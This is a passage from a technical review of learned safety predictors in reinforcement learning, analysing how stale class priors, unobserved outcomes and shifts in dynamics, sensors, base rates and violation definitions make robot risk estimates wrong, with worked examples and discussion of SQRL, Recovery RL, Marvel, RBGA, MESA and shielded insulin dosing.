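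SSkP's loss already contains a correction of this kind. It averages over the positives and the unlabelled pairs separately, and gives the positives a weight of $\lambda$, the class prior. The positives as a group therefore keep the same weight as uneventful pairs accumulate, even after a million online steps, when the 100,000 recorded transitions make up only about 9% of the data.

### A class prior that goes stale

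As the agent grows safer, the true share of unsafe pairs falls, but Zhang and Guo describe no step that re-estimates the prior.

PU learning multiplies each recorded accident frequency by $\lambda/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the share of all pairs that are positive. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\ell$ both start at 0.02, and $\ell$ later falls to 0.005 while $\lambda$ stays the same. Each prediction is then four times the accident frequency, up to a maximum of 1. A skill that leads to an accident one time in ten gets a risk of 0.4. Every skill that leads to an accident more than one time in four gets a risk of 1, so the planner can't distinguish a fairly dangerous skill from one that nearly always ends in a fall. In a system that blocks actions above a risk threshold, the higher predictions would also block more actions, so the agent would have fewer accidents and $\ell$ would fall further.

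A fixed prior does more harm when the environment becomes more dangerous. Suppose a robot has no wetness sensor, and its predictor trained on ten-step dry walks with the correct prior of 0.18. After rain, the robot falls in 65 walks out of 100. The developer discards the old data and retrains the predictor on wet walks alone. If every walk looks the same to the predictor, it gives them all one prediction $p$, and the PU loss becomes

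$$-\lambda \log p - (1-\lambda)\log(1-p).$$

This is lowest at $p = \lambda$, so the predictor still gives 0.18. More wet walks won't change that estimate, because in this loss the prior sets the overall level of risk and the data only determine which pairs are riskier than others.

SSkP's planner only compares skills, so it may still choose the best one available, but a system with a threshold would keep sending the robot onto the ledge. As a simple safeguard, a developer can raise $\lambda$ whenever the share of recent pairs followed by an accident exceeds it, because the unsafe share can't be lower than that. This doesn't help when the agent grows safer, since a low accident rate may mean either that the environment is safe or that the agent avoids its dangers.

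### Outcomes that the agent never sees

Even with a perfect mixture and prior, the agent learns only about the actions it takes. The predictor influences which actions the agent takes, so it influences its own future training data.

Suppose the predictor was trained when the ledge was wet, and the ledge is now dry. Four out of five ten-step walks would now be safe, but the predictor still gives the walk a risk of 0.65. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the robot stays off the ledge. It then collects no data there, and the estimate remains 0.65.

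In the opposite case, the predictor was trained on a dry ledge and the ledge is now wet. It estimates the risk of the walk at 0.18, so the robot sets out, and falls after ten steps on average. Each fall goes into the training data until the estimate passes the threshold, so the robot learns only by having the accidents that the predictor was supposed to prevent.

Accidents therefore correct the predictor's missed dangers over time, while its false alarms can persist indefinitely. A predictor that learns this way tends to become too cautious. The violation count doesn't show this excess caution, because avoiding a safe state causes no violations.

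The bias is weaker when the agent sometimes takes actions that the predictor rates as dangerous. SQRL takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk when all candidates exceed the threshold, and Recovery RL executes its recovery actions without checking them. SSkP always executes some skill, so it will try the ledge if every other option is rated riskier. A neural network may also lower its risk estimate for a blocked action after similar actions turn out well.

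In SSkP, Zhang and Guo take the skills for most online pairs from the skill prior network, so a skill that the planner always rejects can still enter the unlabelled pool. This may lower the skill's predicted risk when the predictor has overestimated it, but it can just as easily do so when the skill really is risky.

A recovery policy hides outcomes in another way. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the task policy and the recovery policy acting together. If the recovery policy reliably pulls the robot back from the edge, the critic assigns fairly low risk to going near it, and the task policy can go closer. The estimate is correct as long as recovery works. If rain makes stepping back as slippery as stepping forward, the critic underestimates the risk wherever the robot had relied on stepping back.

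A fixed safety rule avoids stale data and forgetting. In their game-playing system, Cai and colleagues assume that someone supplies a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. The agent may propose any action, but the system executes the nearest allowed one and stores only that action. On 26 games, with 100,000 steps of play in each, the system reached a mean normalised score of 3.02, which they report is 45% higher than earlier methods that combine recorded and new data.

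Such a rule can only be as accurate as its writer's knowledge. If it wrongly forbids the dry ledge, the agent can't discover the mistake, and if it wrongly allows a wet ledge, accidents there won't change it. The guarantee that the agent never acts unsafely means only that it never breaks the rule. A fixed rule is reasonable for a game, but harder to write for a robot whose developers chose a learned predictor because they couldn't specify the danger in advance.

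### Testing the predictor's refusals

To correct a false alarm, an observer has to find out what would have happened if the agent had ignored it. Starting from even odds that the ledge is wet or dry, the observer needs about 58 steps on a dry ledge to be 95% sure it is dry, and the agent falls slightly more than once on average during those steps. Reaching the same certainty about a wet ledge takes about four falls.

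In SQRL's pre-training, Srinivasan and colleagues sample actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. This can find dangers the predictor missed, but it doesn't test actions above the threshold. An agent sampling this way would never choose the ten-step walk, because the walk's estimated risk is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.2.

It could still help indirectly if the robot also meets shorter ledges. Two wet steps have a risk of 0.19, so a predictor trained on wet ledges allows them. About 29 such walks on dry ledges give the robot its 58 steps of evidence. The predictor then has to generalize from short walks to long ones. A critic can do this if it treats each step on a long ledge like a step on a short one, but a classifier that has only seen falls on long ledges may not.

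A developer can instead let the agent take a small random share of the blocked actions. If the robot takes one in fifty of the ten-step walks that the predictor blocks, it needs about 320 attempts to collect 58 dry steps. Because the agent chooses at random, the developer knows how likely each trial was and can weight it accordingly, so that the data represent all blocked actions. But on a wet ledge, 65 of every 100 trials end in a fall. That failure rate may be acceptable for a small robot on a mat, but not for a car.

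Supervised trials reduce the damage from falls. A person can tether the robot and let it walk the ledge six or seven times. The tether must not support the robot so much that it hides slips. The person also has to decide which blocked actions are worth testing, because blocking an action doesn't show whether the alarm was true or false.

Human labels require no trials, but a person watching a robot can't easily judge whether its next step has a 2% or a 10% chance of a slip. They can immediately see that the ledge is dry, so it may be more useful to ask people about conditions the sensors miss, and give the predictor their answers as input, than to ask them to label individual actions.

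### Pessimism left over from offline training

The false alarms so far came from a change in the environment, but offline training can also produce them deliberately. CPQ raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, and *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) similarly requires the average cost estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions together to reach at least a chosen level. This does little harm while the agent stays close to the recordings. Once the agent starts to learn online, it needs to distinguish dangerous unfamiliar actions from safe ones, and these estimates don't separate the two.

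In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) show how this can hold an agent back. In a simulated task called BallCircle, they started one agent with a policy and critics from offline training, and another with random networks. The pre-trained agent began well but barely improved. For a long time, its cost stayed far below the limit of 20 while its reward remained low, and the randomly initialized agent overtook it.

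They trace this to two properties of the cost critic. Offline training had raised its estimates for unfamiliar actions, and because most recorded steps had no cost, the critic predicted costs near zero for familiar ones. The agent could therefore keep its predicted cost low by repeating recorded actions. No threshold blocked other actions, but the agent learned to avoid them, so it didn't collect the data that would have corrected the critic.

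Their method, Marvel, retrains the critic before the agent acts. This step, *value pre-alignment*, uses the same recordings but drops the penalty on unfamiliar actions. The new target for the cost estimate is

$$c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[Q_c(s',a') - \alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pre-trained policy, which stays fixed during this step. The last term raises the estimated cost where the policy is undecided between many actions, and $\alpha_c$ controls by how much. A similar term in the reward critic raises estimated reward in the same places, which encourages the agent to explore them. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger constant for reward than for cost, so that the cost estimates stay more accurate.

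The critic's initial error is provably multiplied by $\gamma$ with each round of retraining. At a discount of 0.99, it falls to a tenth after about 230 rounds. The remaining error depends partly on coverage, meaning how much more often the policy visits any state and action than the recordings do. The proof covers only the pre-trained policy in the recorded environment, so if the recordings come from a dry ledge, pre-alignment brings the critic closer to the correct risk for a dry ledge.

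In practice, the realigned estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues welcome this because it makes the agent explore. That is reasonable when the agent has a cost limit of 20 and can use some of it to learn. But when the first violation is a fall that ends the episode, the same optimism means the predictor has missed a danger.

Marvel also changes how the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost in the agent's objective, is updated. Offline training doesn't supply a value that suits the online phase, and the usual update corrects it slowly, changing it each time by the learning rate times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the multiplier starts at 100 when 1 would be right, the learning rate is 0.01, the cost limit is 20 and the agent incurs no cost. The multiplier then falls by 0.2 per update and takes 495 updates to reach 1. At three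 episodes per update, as in the BallCircle experiment, the agent is too cautious for almost 1,500 episodes. Marvel instead uses a PID controller, which is standard in engineering and responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Marvel also adjusts the controller's settings during training. On BallCircle, the full method reached a much higher reward within a few online updates and kept to the cost limit.

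Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, avoid the inherited critic by training a new cost estimator on online experience alone. Their method is for robot hands, and the safety limit is a budget $d$ for the total cost of an episode. At each step, a fixed policy from offline training (the guide) and a new policy that learns online both propose an action. The estimator predicts the remaining cost of the episode after each one. Leaving out discounting, the agent takes the guide's action if

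$$\hat q_{\text{guide}} \le \min\big(b,\; \hat q_{\text{online}} + \zeta\big),$$

where $b$ is what is left of the budget and $\zeta$ is the extra cost that the developer accepts for the guide's help. If the guide fails this test and the online action fits the budget, the agent takes the online action. If neither fits, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost.

For example, suppose 5 units of budget remain, $\zeta$ is 1, and the guide's action has a predicted cost of 4. If the online action's predicted cost is 6, the agent follows the guide. If the online action's predicted cost is 2 instead, the guide's is too much higher, so the online policy acts.

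The new estimator has no built-in pessimism, but it also starts with no information about danger. Yu and colleagues prove that when the chosen action fits the remaining budget, past cost plus expected future cost exceeds $d$ by at most the estimator's largest error. That error is likely to be greatest early in training, when the estimator has had little data and the agent relies most on the guide. The period in which the guide may act shrinks to zero during training, and the budget check ends with it. After that, the online policy acts without the check, and safety depends on the policy's own constrained training.

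A budget is of little use for the accidents in most of the work above. If an episode ends at the first fall, the robot has used none of its budget before then, so $b$ always equals $d$. The test on the guide's action then reduces to an ordinary risk threshold and the comparison with the online action. The method makes more sense for a robot hand that can survive several hard knocks in one task. Yu and colleagues report better policies with strong safety on a benchmark of such tasks. They describe safe learning that moves from recordings to online practice as relatively underexplored, and the earlier methods they list, such as GOLD and FOSP, had not dealt with robot hands.

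### Whether updating helps

Few experiments isolate the effect of updating. In the block-lifting test, Recovery RL's score fell far more without pre-training than without online updates, but part of the difference comes from using the ratio of successes to violations as the score. An agent without pre-training has its accidents early, and they stay in the total. Suppose two agents each succeed 500 times. One has 50 violations at the start and none afterwards, and the other has 10 spread over the whole run. With 1 added to each count, their scores are 9.8 and 45.5, although the first agent is safer by the end. The test therefore shows that pre-training prevents early accidents, but not which predictor is more accurate later. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed online updates, they froze the recovery policy as well as the critic, so even the small loss they found isn't due to the critic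 alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with and without online training of the safety critic on the Minitaur. With online training, the robot fell less often on average during pre-training and earned significantly more reward during fine-tuning at a faster speed. They attribute the higher reward to a less pessimistic critic, which would mean that online training helped mainly by removing false alarms.

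It is unclear, though, what they switched off. In the plot's caption, they mention online training only for pre-training, and their published fine-tuning procedure contains no critic update, although they describe the critic as able to adapt alongside the policy. They also use "online" for the small store of recent episodes. The comparison may therefore show the effect of how the critic was trained beforehand, not the effect of continuing to train it on the new task.

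Zhang and Guo present continuous adaptation as part of SSkP, but they report no run with a frozen predictor in the main experiments or the supplement. In their tests, they removed the predictor or simplified the planner, so their results don't show whether the benefit of updating is large or close to zero. Li and colleagues kept their failure predictor fixed on a real robot arm and still had far fewer failures, which suggests that updating isn't always necessary when deployment resembles the recordings.

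## How a changed environment makes the predictor wrong

A fixed predictor stays accurate only while deployment resembles the recordings it was trained on. The true risk of an action depends on how the environment responds, what the agent does next and which events count as violations. The predictor estimates that risk from sensor readings, after training on recordings that contain particular states and a particular proportion of accidents. Any of these factors can be different in deployment.

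| What changes | Example on the ledge | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | The robot walks nearer the edge than the demonstrator did | Either kind, since the data don't constrain the estimate |
| Policy | The robot takes long strides where the demonstrator took careful steps | Missed dangers, or false alarms if the robot is the more careful one |
| Dynamics | Rain makes the ledge slippery | Missed dangers, or false alarms if a wet ledge dries |
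| Sensor readings | A moisture sensor starts to read too low | Missed dangers, or false alarms if it reads too high |
| Base rate of accidents | The demonstrator staged half of the falls | False alarms, or missed dangers if accidents were rarer in the recordings |
| Definition of unsafe | A stumble now counts as a violation | Missed dangers, or false alarms if the definition becomes looser |

### New states

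Suppose the agent visits different states from the demonstrator, but the true risk of each state and action stays the same. Write $x$ for a state-action pair, $p(x)$ for its frequency in the recordings, $q(x)$ for its frequency in deployment and $\ell(x) \ge 0$ for the predictor's error on it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_p[\ell(x)].$$

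The expected error in deployment is at most the largest density ratio, $q/p$, times the expected error on the recorded data. A developer should estimate the error on the recorded data from recordings kept out of training, because a network's error on its training examples usually underestimates it.

For example, suppose 1% of the recorded steps are close to the edge, and a faster robot spends 20% of its steps there. The largest density ratio is 20, so an average error of 0.01 on the recordings could grow to 0.20 in deployment. The error grows by this much if every step near the edge ends in a fall and the predictor gives those steps a risk of 0 but is perfect everywhere else.

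If the recordings contain no steps near the edge, $p(x)$ is zero there and the ratio is infinite. The bound then places no limit on the predictor's error near the edge, even if the predictor has no error on the recordings. SQRL's safety theorem rules this case out by assuming full coverage. Even with some coverage, a bound of 1 or more is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

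Whether the network overestimates or underestimates risk depends on how it extrapolates. A network trained almost entirely on careful walks will probably rate the edge as safe, while one trained mostly on staged falls may rate every step near the edge as deadly. An agent that searches for low predicted risk also more often visits states whose risk the network underestimates, which raises the density ratio where the error is largest.

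### A new policy

H-step and discounted risk include the agent's later actions, so small changes in individual actions can produce a very different walk. Suppose the demonstrator takes a long stride on half of all steps and the agent on three-quarters. The agent is then 1.5 times as likely to take a long stride on any one step. But the demonstrator takes ten long strides in a row in about 1 of every 1,000 ten-step walks, and the agent in about 1 of every 18, a ratio of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. A predictor that rates sequences of ten actions, as SSkP's does, can therefore have poor coverage of those sequences even when it has good coverage of single actions.

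Testing an agent in the environment where the recordings were made measures only shifts in states and policy. SSkP's tests and Recovery RL's block-lifting test were of this kind, so they don't show how well either predictor works in a changed environment. SQRL's tests changed the task or the friction, but SQRL trained its predictor on the agent's own practice rather than demonstrations. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained safety critics on demonstrated failures and measured their predictions after changing the task's images and layout.

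### New dynamics

When the dynamics change, an estimate can be wrong even for states and actions that appear often in the recordings. How large the error can be depends on how much the dynamics change and for how many steps.

One measure of the change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of next states. Suppose this distance is at most $e$ for every state and action. On the ledge, the probability of slipping at each step rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so $e = 0.08$.

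To bound the error, we can imagine two copies of the robot with the same policy and starting state, one in each environment. A *coupling* links their random outcomes so that they reach the same next state as often as possible, without changing the probabilities for either copy.

1. From a shared state, both copies take the same action and reach the same next state with probability at least $1-e$.
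2. After $H$ steps, they are still together with probability at least $(1-e)^H$.
3. As long as they have stayed together, either both have had a violation or neither has.

The risks can therefore differ only because of runs in which the copies separate:

$$|\rho_H^{\text{new}} - \rho_H^{\text{old}}| \le 1-(1-e)^H.$$

For ten steps on the ledge, the bound is $1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$. The probability of falling is 0.18 on the dry ledge and 0.65 on the wet one, so the true gap is 0.47. The bound is larger because it counts every separation as a difference in outcome. The copies separate when the wet robot slips and the dry one doesn't, but if the dry robot slips later, both have fallen and the outcome is the same.

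For a safety critic, a separation at step $k$ can change the discounted risk by at most $\gamma^k$, and summing over steps gives a bound of $e\gamma/(1-\gamma(1-e))$. With a discount of 0.9, the bound is 0.42. For a robot that keeps walking forever, the true discounted risks are 0.15 and 0.47, a gap of 0.32.

The same argument applies to a change of policy. If the agent's action probabilities differ from the demonstrator's by at most 0.05 in total variation, the risk over ten steps can differ by up to 0.40, even in an unchanged environment.

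These bounds are more useful for understanding the problem than for certifying a robot. A developer rarely knows $e$ before collecting data in the new environment, and a change of 0.01 per step allows a gap of 0.63 over a hundred steps. Total variation also doesn't measure how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulated robot with no randomness carries a heavier load and lands a millimetre short at every step, the old and new outcomes never match exactly, so $e$ is 1 and the bound allows any gap, even though the robot may be just as safe.

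*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in friction, mass or gravity that the agent can't observe. Its method infers the new dynamics while the agent acts, but the paper warns of "false confidence" when the offline data cover extreme dynamics poorly. Another method, MESA, trains the predictor on many environments in advance so that it can adapt.

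### Safe policies on unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated patients with diabetes to measure the effect of new dynamics. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, but it can't observe how strongly insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose or how fast the patient absorbs it. These traits differ between patients, so a new patient can respond differently to the same recommendation even when the agent's observations are the same.

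They tested eight standard algorithms that learn to keep a safety cost within a limit. For each algorithm, they trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. They trained each policy on one patient and then used it to treat nine others.

The main measure was *time in range*, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The targets were a time in range above 80% and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients but missed both for the unseen patients. Their time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, with a time in range of 37%.

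The loss is this large partly because the policies were trained on a single patient. Training on several might have reduced it, but the experiment doesn't test this. The policies also ran without a check on their actions, so the loss shows that constraints learned in training didn't transfer, not that a risk predictor gave wrong estimates.

Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a check on each action before the agent recommends it. A learned dynamics model forecasts blood glucose for the policy's most probable insulin doses, each paired with every possible meal size. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit, the shield makes that combination of dose and meal size less probable. The model adapts to each patient by weighting a set of learned glucose curves to fit the patient's recent data.

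The abstract reports that shielding raised time in range by 13–14%. That is the percentage-point gain for two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Across the eight algorithms, the average gain was 7.8 points in that condition, 4.5 in type 1 and 4.4 in type 2 without a pump. The seven algorithms that had trained successfully lost an average of about 10 points on unseen patients, and the shield added an average of about 6. The comparison is rough because the unshielded scores differ somewhat between the paper's tables, but the shield probably recovered much but not all of the loss.

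The shield also has a guarantee, which covers only the forecast period. Glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as unsafe, and the shield's limit is 80, which leaves a margin of 10. If the model overestimates glucose by more than this margin with probability at most $\alpha$, an action the shield allows leads to unsafe glucose with probability at most $\alpha$.

It is doubtful that 10 mg/dL is enough for new patients. Kwon and colleagues based this value on an error of about 4.4 mg/dL in their main prediction test. In a separate test of how well the model adapts to individual patients, the average absolute error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL, depending on age and type of diabetes, and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. With errors this large, $\alpha$ could be high. The shield may still help if its forecasts distinguish better actions from worse ones, and the improved results suggest they often do.

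It is also unclear how new the test patients were to the dynamics model. Kwon and colleagues describe its training data by age group, not by patient. The model, which was used to correct the policies, may therefore have learned from some of the patients used to test the shield, even though those patients' dynamics were new to the policies.

### Rating a state or an action

A predictor can rate an action directly, or forecast the state the action leads to and rate that state. Ju and colleagues compared the two designs on their simulated four-legged robot.

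The *state-only critic* takes a state as input. To rate an action, the safety layer runs a standard physics model one step ahead and gives the predicted state to the critic. The *state-action critic* takes the current state and the action, and learns from what happened after similar actions in training. Both critics were trained in simulations with varied physics, not from demonstrations. But the state-only critic relies on a standard model with fixed physics, so the predicted state is wrong whenever the real dynamics differ.

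In the test, the robot walked on uneven ground and was pushed harder than in training. At one point, the state-only design's safety estimate dropped to about 0.5, although the next state had a safety value close to 1. This was a false alarm, and the safety layer corrected actions that needed no correction. Ju and colleagues note that the same mismatch can also hide a real danger.

Over five training runs, robots with the state-action critic completed more episodes under pushes and on changed terrain than robots with the state-only critic. With random noise in the robot's actions, the state-action critic was slightly better when the noise was rare, but the state-only critic was better when it was frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action as a direct input, which makes it more sensitive to large, frequent errors in the action. They report these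 results only as curves, which measure how well the robot walked, not how accurate the predictions were.

The state-only design does have one potential advantage. If a developer can measure the new friction, they can put it into the physics model without retraining the critic. However, this corrects only the next step. On the wet ledge, a correct one-step model with a critic trained on the dry ledge would give a ten-step risk of

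$$0.10 + 0.90 \times (1-0.98^9) \approx 0.25.$$

This is better than 0.18 but still far below the true 0.65, because the critic assumes that the other nine steps are dry.

Ju and colleagues also measured the state-action critic's errors under pushes on flat ground, where it had trained, and on uneven ground. Missed dangers rose from 8% on flat ground to 18% on uneven ground, while false alarms fell from 7% to 6%. Warnings came an average of 30 steps before a failure on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. They call missed dangers "false positives", the reverse of the usage here. They also report an accuracy of only 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, which is too low to fit these error rates, so the figures are weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the change.

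### New sensor readings

A predictor can also fail when the real danger stays the same but looks different to the robot. Suppose the robot now has a moisture sensor, and its predictor correctly gives a ten-step walk a risk of 0.65 on a wet ledge and 0.18 on a dry one. If the sensor breaks and always reads "dry", the predictor gives 0.18 on the wet ledge. Even thousands of recorded walks on wet ledges wouldn't help, because the faulty reading matches the recordings of dry ledges.

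The direction of the error is harder to foresee when the predictor uses camera images. Shithil and Liu tested critics on two simulated robot-arm tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on one task with a real arm, plugging in a USB connector. They changed the images and layout in the simulations, and added distracting objects and rearranged cables around the real arm. The table gives the results for a critic trained with SQRL's objective, counting unsafe runs without an alarm as missed dangers and safe runs with an alarm as false alarms.

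| Task | Missed dangers: familiar | Missed dangers: shifted | False alarms: familiar | False alarms: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 23% | 39% | 7% | 29% |
| Nut | 77% | 62% | 19% | 41% |
| USB connector | 42% | 49% | 19% | 35% |

False alarms rose on all three tasks and missed dangers rose on two, although the rise on the USB task is about the size of the variation between runs. On the nut task, the critic caught more dangers after the shift only because it raised more alarms overall. It flagged 38% of the unsafe runs and 41% of the safe ones, so its alarms no longer helped distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. The test changed appearance and layout together, so it can't separate the effect of new sensor readings from that of new states.

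Moving the threshold wouldn't be enough to fix a critic that misses more dangers and also raises more false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more dangers but raise even more false alarms.

Shithil and Liu's own method also raises an alarm when there is too little evidence for the critic's estimate. It was more accurate overall, but shift still increased its rate of missed dangers on every task: from 8% to 27% with the blocks, from 34% to 52% with the nut and from 18% to 43% with the USB connector. Its false alarms rose only on the block task.

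A developer might train a predictor on altered images to prepare it for such changes. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which concerns a robot policy driven by images and written instructions, points out that a monitor trained on one kind of alteration may learn to recognise the alteration instead of the coming failure. If most runs with a tilted camera fail, for example, the tilt predicts failure well in that dataset but poorly elsewhere. The remedy is to test the monitor on alterations left out of its training. Conformal thresholds, which developers set from errors on a calibration set, don't remove the problem, because their guarantee may not hold after such a shift.

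### A new base rate of accidents

Even if every situation looks and behaves as it did in the recordings, accidents may be more or less common. For this case, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. Let $\pi$ be the accident rate in the recordings, $\pi'$ the rate in deployment, and $r$ the predicted risk for a situation $x$. With $y=1$ for an accident, the odds of an accident in the recordings are

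$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much more common the situation is among accidents than among safe outcomes. If this stays the same, only the second fraction changes, and the corrected risk $r'$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a predictor is trained on data with a 5% accident rate and deployed where the rate is 20%. It puts an action's risk at 0.10, or odds of 1/9. The base-rate odds rise from 1/19 to 1/4, a factor of 4.75, so the corrected odds are about 0.53 and the corrected risk is about 0.35. With a threshold of 0.2, the uncorrected prediction would wrongly class the action as safe.

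The correction is valid when the original predictions were calibrated and only the proportions of accidents and safe outcomes have changed. The situations that precede each outcome must look as they did before. This holds by design when a developer trains on balanced batches, as Lipton and colleagues did, if the examples of each outcome are representative. A rating of 0.5 learned at an artificial accident rate of 50% is then corrected to 0.01 if the natural rate is 1%. The condition may hold roughly for staged accidents, but only if they resemble the accidents that the agent would have by itself.

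The correction is not valid when only some situations become more dangerous. Suppose the robot walks equally often on two dry ledges, each with a ten-step risk of 0.18, and rain then wets one of them. The overall accident rate rises to 0.42, and the correction raises both predictions to 0.42. The right values are 0.65 for the wet ledge and 0.18 for the dry one. At a threshold of 0.2, the robot correctly avoids the wet ledge but also avoids the dry one, whose risk is still below the threshold.

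Sensor changes can alter the accident rate too, because the agent usually relies on the same sensors as the predictor. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that simulated robots completed their tasks 79% of the time without any change, 34% after changes to the camera and 37% with sensor noise. A failed task isn't necessarily an accident, but the accident rate could rise in the same way. Bayes' rule can't correct the predictions here, because the images have changed along with the failure rate.

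Finding the new rate is also difficult, because counting accidents takes time and requires accidents to happen. If the predictor is already blocking actions, the observed rate applies only to the actions it allowed. The correction also makes no difference to SSkP's planner, which only compares predictions.

The base rate of unsafe runs also affects what share of alarms are correct, even when the rates of missed dangers and false alarms stay the same. After the shift on the block task, Shithil and Liu's SQRL-style critic flagged 61% of unsafe runs and 29% of safe ones. If half of all runs were unsafe, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If only 5% were unsafe, 1,000 runs would produce about 31 correct alarms and 276 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. The base rate also matters for their own system, because they set its thresholds on 50 successful runs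 and 50 failures and then kept them fixed.

### A new definition of unsafe

When the definition of a violation changes, a predictor may still accurately estimate the risk under the old definition. Suppose a robot trained to avoid falls now carries glassware, so any stumble also counts as a violation. If it stumbles or falls with probability 0.06 at each dry step, its ten-step risk under the new definition is 0.46, but the predictor still gives 0.18. Training on more recordings with the old labels would only reinforce the estimate of 0.18.

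When the definition of a violation changes, the predictor's error is at most the probability of entering a state that counts as a violation under only one of the definitions, old or new. The predictor misses dangers if the new definition is stricter and raises false alarms if it is looser. In Shithil and Liu's USB task, the arm must not enter certain regions of a motherboard or press too hard. On a board with a different layout, the same movement could become forbidden or harmless, even though the robot's dynamics haven't changed.

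This is often the easiest shift to correct, because the old recordings may contain the necessary information. If they include the robot's joint positions, a developer can find the stumbles, relabel the data and retrain the predictor without any new accidents. But if the old episodes ended at an event that is now harmless, they don't show what would have happened next. Relabelling also can't supply a relevant measurement that the recordings lack, such as contact force.

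As an alternative to their predictive shield for diabetes treatment, Kwon and colleagues tried fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. The rules stopped insulin doses when glucose was below 100 mg/dL and falling, but required a correction for high glucose only above 250, while the evaluation counted anything above 180 as too high. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the rules cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. By the evaluation's definition, the rules left patients worse off, with time in range falling from 78.7% to 73.2%.

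## Predictors trained to adapt to new dynamics

A predictor trained on a dry ledge can need hundreds of falls to correct itself on a wet one. An observer who knows that the ledge is either dry or wet needs only about four, because they already know what can change and by how much. Meta-learning gives a predictor similar information by training it on recordings from several environments with different dynamics, so that a little data from a new environment is enough to correct it.

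### A starting point that adapts quickly

The simplest approach is to train one critic on all the recordings, then train it further on data from the new environment. If the recordings came equally from dry and wet ledges and the critic had no input for wetness, it would learn a slip probability of 0.06 from the pooled data, halfway between 0.02 for dry ledges and 0.10 for wet ones.

Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, instead use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general technique that Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Let $L_i(\psi)$ be the error of a critic with parameters $\psi$ on data from environment $i$. Pooled training minimises the average of these errors. MAML minimises the average error *after* one training step of size $\alpha$ on each environment:

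$$\min_\psi\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

A predictor with just two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows the difference. Its estimate of the slip probability is their product, and it is trained on the squared error with a step size of 0.05. Under pooled training, all pairs with a product of 0.06 are equally good. If both parameters are 0.245, one training step on the wet ledge closes only about 1% of the gap between 0.06 and 0.10. If $u$ is 3.16 and $v$ is 0.019, the product is still 0.06, but one step on the wet ledge moves it to 0.10, and one step on the dry ledge moves it to 0.02. MAML favours the second pair. A real critic has many thousands of parameters, so it can be prepared for quick changes in many more ways.

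Quick adaptation also makes a predictor more sensitive to chance. The robot has a 35% chance of not slipping at all in ten steps on the wet ledge. After one training update on data without slips, the fast predictor would estimate a slip probability of 0, while the slow one would stay near 0.06. If the robot took 100 steps on the ledge, the observed slip rate would usually be within 0.03 of the true 0.10.

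### MESA's three phases

MESA (meta-learning for safe adaptation) prepares a safety critic for Recovery RL, in which a recovery policy takes over when predicted risk is too high.

1. **Meta-learning.** The algorithm samples data from five training datasets at a time, takes a trial step on each, and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce the errors after those steps. It repeats this 10,000 times, or 15,000 for the legged robots.
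2. **Adaptation.** The critic trains on a small dataset from the new environment for 500 steps, or 100 in the navigation tasks. The recovery policy learns from the same dataset to choose actions with low predicted risk. MESA doesn't use the MAML objective for this policy.
3. **Online learning.** The agent learns its task in the new environment under the protection of the critic and the recovery policy, which both continue to train on its experience.

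Luo and colleagues expect the critic to be too pessimistic at first, because its training data contain many violations by other policies. They consider this desirable, since the critic should become less pessimistic as it learns from the agent's own behaviour. But this can happen only if the agent still gathers evidence about actions the critic wrongly rejects.

When the recovery policy overrides an action, the published algorithm stores the proposed action for training the critic and the executed one for training the task policy, which is the reverse of what Recovery RL does. If the task policy proposed a dangerous stride and the recovery policy stepped back, a critic trained this way would learn that the stride was safe. This is probably a misprint, as Luo and colleagues say that they follow Recovery RL.

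### Where meta-learning helped

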